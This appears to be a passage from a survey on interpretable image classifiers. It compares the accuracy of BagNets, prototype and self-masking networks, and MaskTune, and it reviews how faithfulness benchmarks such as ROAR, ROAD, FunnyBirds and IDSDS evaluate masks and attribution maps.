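A BagNet is a ResNet-50 with much smaller receptive fields. It collects evidence for each class from small patches and ignores how they are arranged, such as whether a bird's bill and wing are in the right places. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) reports that with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct class was among the top five guesses for 87.6% of images. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 93%. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, BagNet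 was about as accurate as AlexNet, a network from 2012. You et al. measured a top-guess accuracy of 49.9% for a BagNet on ImageNet-S, compared with 90.3% for their vision transformer, although the transformer is also a stronger architecture.

For their prototype network, Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, keep a pretrained backbone frozen and learn a codebook of typical feature vectors from the training images. For each entry, the network finds the best match anywhere in the image, then multiplies these match scores by non-negative weights to get the class scores. With ResNet-50, the accuracies in percent were:

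| Model | Birds (CUB-200) | Cars | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 84.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 92.8 |
| ProtoQuant | 82.5 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 95.4 |

Older designs can lose far more accuracy. PIP-Net, a prototype network, scored 80.8% on dogs with ConvNeXt-tiny, compared with 92.0% for the ordinary network. Many prototype networks have also done poorly on ImageNet, which ProtoQuant was designed to address.

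*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) trains the backbone as well. It reserves a few feature maps for each class, and the activations of all the maps sum to 1 at every position, so a position that strongly supports "duck" can't also strongly support "goose". The network keeps the highest value in each map and chooses the class whose reserved maps best match the overall pattern of high values. Carretero and colleagues report that OPAL consistently beat ordinary convolutional networks with the same backbones on five datasets of birds, cars, pets, dogs and flowers.

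The OPAL paper describes the image patch at each highest value in the feature map as the exact evidence for that value. This is true of the position in the feature map but not of the pixels, because a position in a deep layer can draw on most or all of the photograph. Access to so much of the photograph may partly explain why OPAL loses no accuracy. BagNets do restrict each piece of evidence to a small patch, and they lose more accuracy as a result.

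### When hiding the background helps or hurts

A network that hides the background loses useful clues but also avoids misleading ones. Xiao and colleagues measured both effects by training the same network on different versions of ImageNet-9:

| Training images | Test: original photographs | Test: random backgrounds | Test: objects on black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 86.0% | 53.6% | 63.2% |
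| Random backgrounds | 73.2% | 71.5% | 74.9% |
| Objects on black | 54.6% | 35.9% | 84.2% |

Training with random backgrounds raised accuracy by 18 points on images with random backgrounds but lowered it by 13 points on the original photographs. At these rates, ignoring the background raises average accuracy only if more than about 41% of the images have an unrelated background.

The last row is more encouraging for self-masking models, which hide the background both in training and in use. A network trained and tested on objects alone reached 84.2% accuracy, compared with 86.0% for complete photographs. An accurate mask may therefore reduce accuracy very little when the object is clear, even though an ordinary classifier relies heavily on context. The black fill reveals the object's outline, though, which may have helped the network.

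Misleading backgrounds can reduce accuracy more than random ones. For 87.5% of objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a classifier predict the background's class. They also found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to resist misleading backgrounds better, so robustness need not reduce ordinary accuracy.

Masking should reduce accuracy most when the object is hard to recognise without context. Xiao and colleagues mention blurred or distorted objects, and the 8-point loss for SANM on the tiny images of CIFAR-100 fits this explanation.

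Textures can be a problem too. A small patch may be enough to recognise tree bark, but it can't show a pattern whose repeats are wider than the patch.

Diffuse signs of disease are harder still. Suppose a lung condition adds a faint haze to all 49 cells of a feature grid, with independent noise in each cell. Averaging over n cells raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √n, so a mask that keeps 12 cells gives about half the ratio of the full grid. The large loss for Sum-of-Parts on CosmoGrid may have a similar cause, since information about the universe is spread across the whole map.

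### MaskTune: hiding what the classifier already uses

Masks can also make a classifier use more of the image. In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) argue against discarding backgrounds altogether, because people use context too and because a spurious feature can be part of the object. Their method uses a fully trained classifier to compute a Grad-CAM-style map for every training image. It blacks out the pixels that score more than two standard deviations above the map's average, then trains the classifier on the masked images for one more pass at a low learning rate. A classifier that recognised ducks by the lake, for example, then has to use other features.

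MaskTune doesn't make a classifier inherently interpretable, because the classifier uses complete images afterwards, but it improves accuracy on the hardest groups. In one test, the classifier had to identify celebrities' hair colour when blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 78.0%, while average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 91.3%. The next-best method that used no group labels reached 55.0% on the worst group. Masking the background couldn't have helped much, since the misleading cues are in the person's face.

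On a version of Waterbirds corrected by Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, worst-group accuracy rose from 80.8% to 86.4%, but average accuracy fell by 1 point. In the original dataset, some species had the wrong label and some backgrounds contained extra birds. Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary network scored only 60% on that original version, so results from the two versions aren't comparable.

MaskTune hides whatever the map highlights, whether or not it is spurious. If a classifier already recognises ducks by their bills, the extra training could make it rely on the lake instead. Limiting this training to one pass through the data reduces the risk, because the classifier forgets less of what it has learned. The method also depends on the map correctly showing what the classifier uses.

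### Masked models and their baselines

The table below shows accuracy in percent on ordinary test images and on images with changed backgrounds. The AIM figures are for Alshami and colleagues' ConvNeXt-tiny model with two masks and a 25% target. The baseline for iFAM is a fine-tuned vision transformer without a mask. This baseline is weak on changed backgrounds, where a frozen transformer reaches about 76%. The SANM figures are for its masked predictions. MaskTune masks images only during training.

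On ordinary images, four of the five models stay within about 2 points of their baselines. The exception is Sum-of-Parts, the only one whose classifier never trained on masked images or features. Training the classifier with the masks therefore seems to avoid most of the loss in accuracy, although the models differ in many other ways. On images with changed backgrounds, the gains range from 3 to 18 points.

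| Model | Ordinary test | Baseline | With masking | Changed backgrounds | Baseline | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | CUB-200 | 87.9 | 87.8 | TravelingBirds | 59.5 | 77.4 |
| iFAM, four parts | CUB-200 | 89.4 | 90.1 | Waterbird200 | 68.4 | 86.1 |
| SANM | ImageNet | 70.2 | 68.0 | ImageNet, new scenes | 57.2 | 60.0 |
| MaskTune | ImageNet-9 | 96.3 | 95.6 | ImageNet-9, random | 75.6 | 78.6 |
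| Sum-of-Parts | ImageNet-S | 90.3 | 73.3 | – | – | – |

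## Comparing the faithfulness of built-in masks and post-hoc maps

A built-in mask shows which parts of an image its model was allowed to use, while a post-hoc map estimates which parts a different model did use. Most tests turn both into a ranking of pixels and compare scores, but a difference in score can come from the explanation, the model behind it or the test.

Built-in masks and post-hoc maps also differ in what they explain. A selector fixes its mask before the predictor chooses a class, while Grad-CAM, RISE and many other methods explain one class at a time. Formby and colleagues suspect that this difference is why SANM's masks often included regions that post-hoc maps left out. In a photograph of a duck beside a goose, a good mask may show both birds, but a good map for "duck" should mark only the duck. A test based on evidence for a single class would penalise the mask for showing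 the goose.

### Agreement and validity

A definition from research on language models helps to separate these issues. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness relative to a particular kind of change to the model's input or internal state. An explanation has to meet two conditions. Agreement means that it predicts the effect of the change to within a tolerance ξ:

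|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where Δ is the observed change in the output and Δ̂ is the change that the explanation implies. Validity means that training prepared the model for inputs changed in this way.

Suppose a map gives a duck's bill a score of 3, and deleting the bill lowers the "duck" output by 2.8. The difference of 0.2 is within a tolerance of 0.5, so the map meets the agreement condition. But if the bill is deleted by painting a black square over it, and the model never trained on black squares, the validity condition fails, and the square itself may have caused part of the drop.

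A mask of zeros and ones implies that changing the hidden pixels does not affect the prediction. This is true for iFAM's second stage as long as the mask stays the same, because the predictor ignores hidden patches. It may be false for AIM, because features at the open cells can carry information from hidden pixels. In both models, rerunning the selector on the changed image may also produce a different mask. Neither mask shows the effect of removing one of several visible regions.

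### Insertion and deletion scores

Insertion and deletion tests add or remove pixels, so their validity depends on the value used to fill the removed pixels. The comparison between SANM's masks and Occlusion was fair in this respect because both explained the same classifier, which had been trained with the noise used in the test.

Comparing SANM with Grad-CAM maps of an ordinary ResNet-18 would be less fair, because only SANM's classifier would have been trained with the noise. In the insertion test, starting from noise would probably keep the ordinary network's confidence low for longer, which would favour SANM. In the deletion test, adding noise would make its confidence fall sooner, which would favour Grad-CAM.

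The total scores also don't show where an explanation does well. Formby and colleagues found that Occlusion's curves were steeper over the first 20% of pixels, so it was better at picking out the few most important ones. The masks did better after that, although Occlusion overtook them again on insertion once about 60% of the pixels had been restored.

Even among post-hoc methods applied to one network, the fill can determine which one scores best. *Back to the Baseline* computed deletion scores for more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and the ranking changed substantially with the fill. The ranking also changed with the fill in vision transformers. Even for a linear model, the theoretically best method depends on the fill.

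Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, point out another problem with comparing different models: the scores depend on how confident each model is. If one model's deletion score is 0.21, a second model whose map ranks the pixels identically, but which is always two thirds as confident, would score 0.14. The second model would have a better (lower) deletion score and a worse insertion score, even though the explanations are the same.

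### ROAR and its successors

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, retrain the classifier on damaged images so that the damage is familiar to it. In their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), they replace the pixels that a method ranks highest with the average colour, in both the training and the test images, then train a new network from scratch. A method scores better the further the new network's accuracy falls.

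In a control experiment for ROAR, an ordinary ResNet-50 was 0.5% accurate on ImageNet photographs with a random 90% of their pixels replaced. A ResNet-50 retrained on such images reached 63.5%, compared with 76.7% on complete images. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the unfamiliar input rather than lost evidence. Under ROAR, plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine 15 noisy versions of such maps did much better.

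However, ROAR tests a new network, which may use different evidence than the network that produced the explanation. If a duck's head or wing alone is enough to identify it, removing the head leaves accuracy unchanged, even if the original network relied on the head.

Hooker and colleagues also note that when a model selects its inputs, whatever it already ignores has to stay hidden during retraining, or the new network will start using it. A fair ROAR test of a self-masking classifier would therefore start from masked images. A test of post-hoc maps starts from complete images, so the two tests would begin at different accuracies.

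The retrained network can also learn a code in the mask. Rong and colleagues separate the sources of its accuracy with an identity:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

Here x′ is the altered image, C is the class, M is the mask, and I measures how much information two variables share. If the fill makes the mask easy to recognise, the last term is close to zero, and everything the mask reveals about the class counts as if it came from the remaining pixels.

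A mask can reveal the class through its shape, which distorts ROAR scores. If the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right, a perfect map leads ROAR to remove the object, but the hole still shows which side it was on. Accuracy stays high, so the map gets a poor score. The reverse version of the test removes the least important pixels first and rewards high accuracy, so a mask that reveals the class raises the map's score instead. EVAL-X avoids this problem by training its evaluator on random masks.

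Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each removed pixel from its neighbours and does not retrain the network. Its rankings of attribution methods had a correlation of 0.84 with those from retrained networks when the most important pixels were removed first, and 0.94 when the least important were removed first. With a constant fill, these correlations were 0.15 and 0.09. Testing one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

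ROAR and ROAD still favour compact shapes. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred existing attribution maps. Blurring has no access to the classifier, so it can't add information about it. Yet it improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD.

A simpler experiment suggests why. On CUB-200, replacing a random half of the pixels left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while replacing one randomly placed rectangle of the same area left it with 28%, although neither choice depended on the model. These tests therefore probably favour the smooth or coarse masks of AIM and SANM over finely speckled gradient maps, whether or not the masks are more faithful.

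### Why a faithful map can have a low EPG score

The EPG score rises with the share of attribution that falls on the object, so it measures faithfulness only if the model relies on the object. Suppose a classifier takes 80% of its evidence for "duck" from the lake and 20% from the bird. An accurate map divides its weight the same way and scores 0.2, while a map that wrongly puts all its weight on the bird scores 1.

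Now suppose that training with a mask makes the model take 80% of its evidence from the bird. An accurate map of this model scores 0.8. The score is up from 0.2 because the model is better, but the two maps are equally faithful. EPG therefore favours self-masking classifiers that ignore the background. The same caveat applies to AIM's EPG gains and to the user study in which people judged where its maps fell.

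Researchers still use a map's location as evidence of its faithfulness. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) cites overlap with object outlines and boxes, along with ROAD scores, as evidence that its method is faithful. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) compares maps with object outlines in models of different sizes and finds that larger models do not consistently produce a better match. This result applies only to localisation, because a map's location and its faithfulness can change separately as models grow.

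### FunnyBirds: removing a known part

A synthetic dataset can come closer to providing a correct answer. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) contains 50 artificial bird species, each with a unique combination of interchangeable beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings. The dataset has 50,000 training and 500 test images, with random background objects, lighting and viewpoints.

A program renders the images, so it can redraw a bird without its beak instead of covering the beak with a patch. Half of the training images have parts missing at random and are labeled with every species that matches the remaining parts. Removing a part therefore produces an image like those used in training, so the test meets the validity condition.

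Three scores, each from 0 to 1, measure different aspects of an explanation:

- Completeness combines several checks. Keeping only the parts marked as important should preserve the prediction, removing them should change it, and irrelevant parts should stay unmarked.
- Correctness compares the importance of each part in the explanation with how far the class score falls when that part disappears. A rank correlation of ρ gives a score of (1 + ρ)/2, so 0.5 means no relationship.
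- Contrastivity tests whether explanations for two different species highlight the parts that belong to each.

The table shows ten of the 24 combinations of model and explanation that Hesse and colleagues tested. Chefer LRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, and Rollout combines a transformer's attention weights across layers.

| Model and explanation | Built in? | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
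|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | Yes | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| ViT-B, Chefer LRP | No | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | No | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | Yes | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients | No | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| ViT-B, RISE | No | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | No | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
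| ViT-B, Rollout | No | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.52 |
| ProtoPNet | Yes | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50, LIME | No | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |

Built-in explanations rank both first and near the bottom. BagNet has the best mean, but ProtoPNet, which compares image patches with learned prototypes, has a correctness score well below 0.5, so the parts it scores higher tend to have smaller real effects. B-cos scores only 0.01 higher than Integrated Gradients, which is close to the 0.008 change in mean score from retraining an ordinary ResNet-50. The architecture matters at least as much as whether the explanation is built in, since Grad-CAM scores 0.86 on VGG-16 and 0.69 on ResNet-50.

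No self-masking classifier was among the 24, and the scoring rules would put one at a disadvantage. LIME gets zeros for correctness and contrastivity because Hesse and colleagues treat its output as a yes-or-no map, which can't rank the parts. Rollout gets a zero for contrastivity because it produces the same map for every class. AIM's mask has both limitations, so its mean could not exceed 0.33 even with perfect completeness. SANM's graded mask could earn a correctness score, but it would still get a zero for contrastivity, so its mean could not exceed 0.67.

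The completeness checks suit masks much better. A tester could count a part as visible if the mask keeps most of its pixels, redraw the bird with only the visible parts, and run the whole model again. This would test sufficiency without a fill value. On the ordinary ResNet-50, LIME preserved the prediction in 94% of images and Grad-CAM in 74%, which gives a baseline for judging AIM.

The birds are simple, and Hesse and colleagues caution against closely comparing different types of explanation. The correctness score also measures the effect of removing only one part at a time, so it misses cases where two parts can replace each other.

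### The same idea on ImageNet

In their later benchmark, Hesse and colleagues apply a similar test to photographs. They divide each image into 16 patches, set one patch at a time to zero, and record how much the class score drops. The in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) is the rank correlation between these drops and the attribution in each patch, averaged over the images. Before testing, they fine-tune every model with one random patch missing from half of its training images. The choice of patch doesn't depend on the image, so it can't encode the class.

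| Model and explanation | IDSDS | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 0.797 | 68.4% |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 0.314 | 75.8% |
| ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients with a noise baseline | 0.255 | 76.9% |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 76.9% |
| ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline | 0.196 | 76.9% |
| ResNet-50, RISE | 0.131 | 76.9% |

The fine-tuning changed which post-hoc method ranked first. Without it, Grad-CAM led Integrated Gradients with a noise baseline by 0.342 to 0.261. The rankings depended far less on what replaced the masked pixels than deletion scores usually do. Rankings using zeros had a correlation of 0.99 with those using random noise and 0.96 with those using blur.

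The two built-in explanations score highest, but the test suits BagNet especially well. BagNet adds up evidence from regions 33 pixels wide, and the deleted patches are 56 pixels wide. Deleting a patch therefore mostly removes that patch's own contribution, which BagNet's map can predict almost by design. An ordinary network combines evidence from distant patches, and separate scores for each patch can't fully describe those combinations.

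Among the models tested, those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally had a lower best IDSDS. Deeper and wider ResNets were harder to explain, and compared with ResNet-50, attribution scores were higher on VGG-16 and lower on ViT-B. A good score on a small network is therefore weak evidence for its type of explanation unless the comparison includes an equally accurate network with a different type.

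This benchmark also left out self-masking classifiers, though its scoring would work for them. Suppose a mask reveals only the four most important of the 16 patches. If all the patches have different effects, the mask can score at most 0.75, because it doesn't rank patches within the revealed and hidden groups. If the 12 hidden patches have no effect, the maximum rises to 0.99. A mask could therefore compete with a graded map if it fully blocked the hidden patches, but it would lose points for any that still had an effect.

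*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) instead trains models to respond to an artificial trigger in the image, then replaces the pixels that an explanation marks with those from the clean original. If the marked pixels cover the trigger, the replacement removes it and leaves a natural image, with no conspicuous hole to reveal the mask.

### Whether explanations help people

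A faithful explanation can still be useless if people can't draw the right conclusion from it. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, argue that researchers have to measure whether people understand a model and can't infer it from other scores. They also want independent evaluators as participants, since experts may find what they already expect.

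Asking people which map they prefer doesn't measure faithfulness. If a classifier relies on the lake in the background to identify ducks, a convincing map that outlines the duck would lead people to expect the classifier to recognize a duck on grass, which it fails to do.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), participants studied attribution maps and then predicted a classifier's output on new images. How much the maps helped varied widely across tasks, which ranged from spotting a bias to understanding the classifier's mistakes. *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested how well people made decisions with a classifier's help. People with attribution maps did worse at identifying dog breeds than the classifier alone. The maps' automatic scores also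 poorly predicted how well people did.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022), the most relevant study for built-in explanations, compared Grad-CAM with BagNet and two prototype networks in experiments with nearly 1,000 people. Both kinds of explanation made participants trust the predictions, including wrong ones, and didn't help them enough to tell right predictions from wrong ones. A likely reason in ProtoPNet's case is that it often matches prototypes with the wrong parts of an image. Hesse and colleagues found that, of 1,000 image patches the network matched with a prototype, only 510 shared a body part with it, and 26% contained no part of the bird.

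None of these studies included a self-masking classifier. iFAM would be well suited to testing whether people can correct a model, because its users can delete a discovered part and rerun the second stage. Participants could choose which parts to delete without seeing the group labels, and researchers could then measure the change in worst-group accuracy. Comparing these participants with a control group that chose parts using only sample photographs would show how much the masks helped.

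### What a fair comparison requires

Each benchmark above solves part of the problem, and a fair test of masks against maps would have to combine their solutions. It would start with three models with the same backbone and pretraining: an ordinary classifier, a self-masking classifier, and a copy of the self-masking classifier with its masks fixed fully open. The third model would show how much of any gain comes from the extra layers and losses.

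The testers should apply the post-hoc methods to all three models. Running Grad-CAM and RISE on the self-masking classifier gives the cleanest comparison, because the mask and the maps then explain the same predictions. To compare them at equal size, the testers could keep only as many of each map's top-ranked pixels as the mask shows. If the mask shows 25% of the image, they would keep the top 25% of each map's pixels.

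All the models should be trained on images with random patches replaced by the same fill value, so that the test images resemble what each model saw in training. For AIM, this means covering pixels in the photograph and rerunning the backbone, not just zeroing its deep features.

An independent evaluator would then classify the visible regions. It should train on random masks similar in size and shape to those in the test, to avoid EVAL-X's weakness with very small masks. High accuracy would show that the visible regions contain evidence for the class. The testers would also need to run the model being explained on those regions, since a region can contain evidence that this model never used.

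Planting cues in the training images would test whether an explanation reveals what the model relied on. One version of each model would train on images where a cue, such as a faint mark in the corner, predicts the label, and another on images where the mark appears at random. Removing the mark would confirm which models depend on it. Suppose a method highlights the mark in 90 of 100 images for the model that depends on it and in 85 of 100 for the other. The method then hardly distinguishes a model that uses the cue from one that doesn't, even though it usually finds the mark. Some cues should be diffuse, like a change in background colour, because compact marks give an advantage to masks that favour small connected regions.

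Finally, the results should include average and worst-group accuracy beside every faithfulness score. A classifier that always predicts "duck" doesn't use the pixels, so any mask would be sufficient for its prediction.
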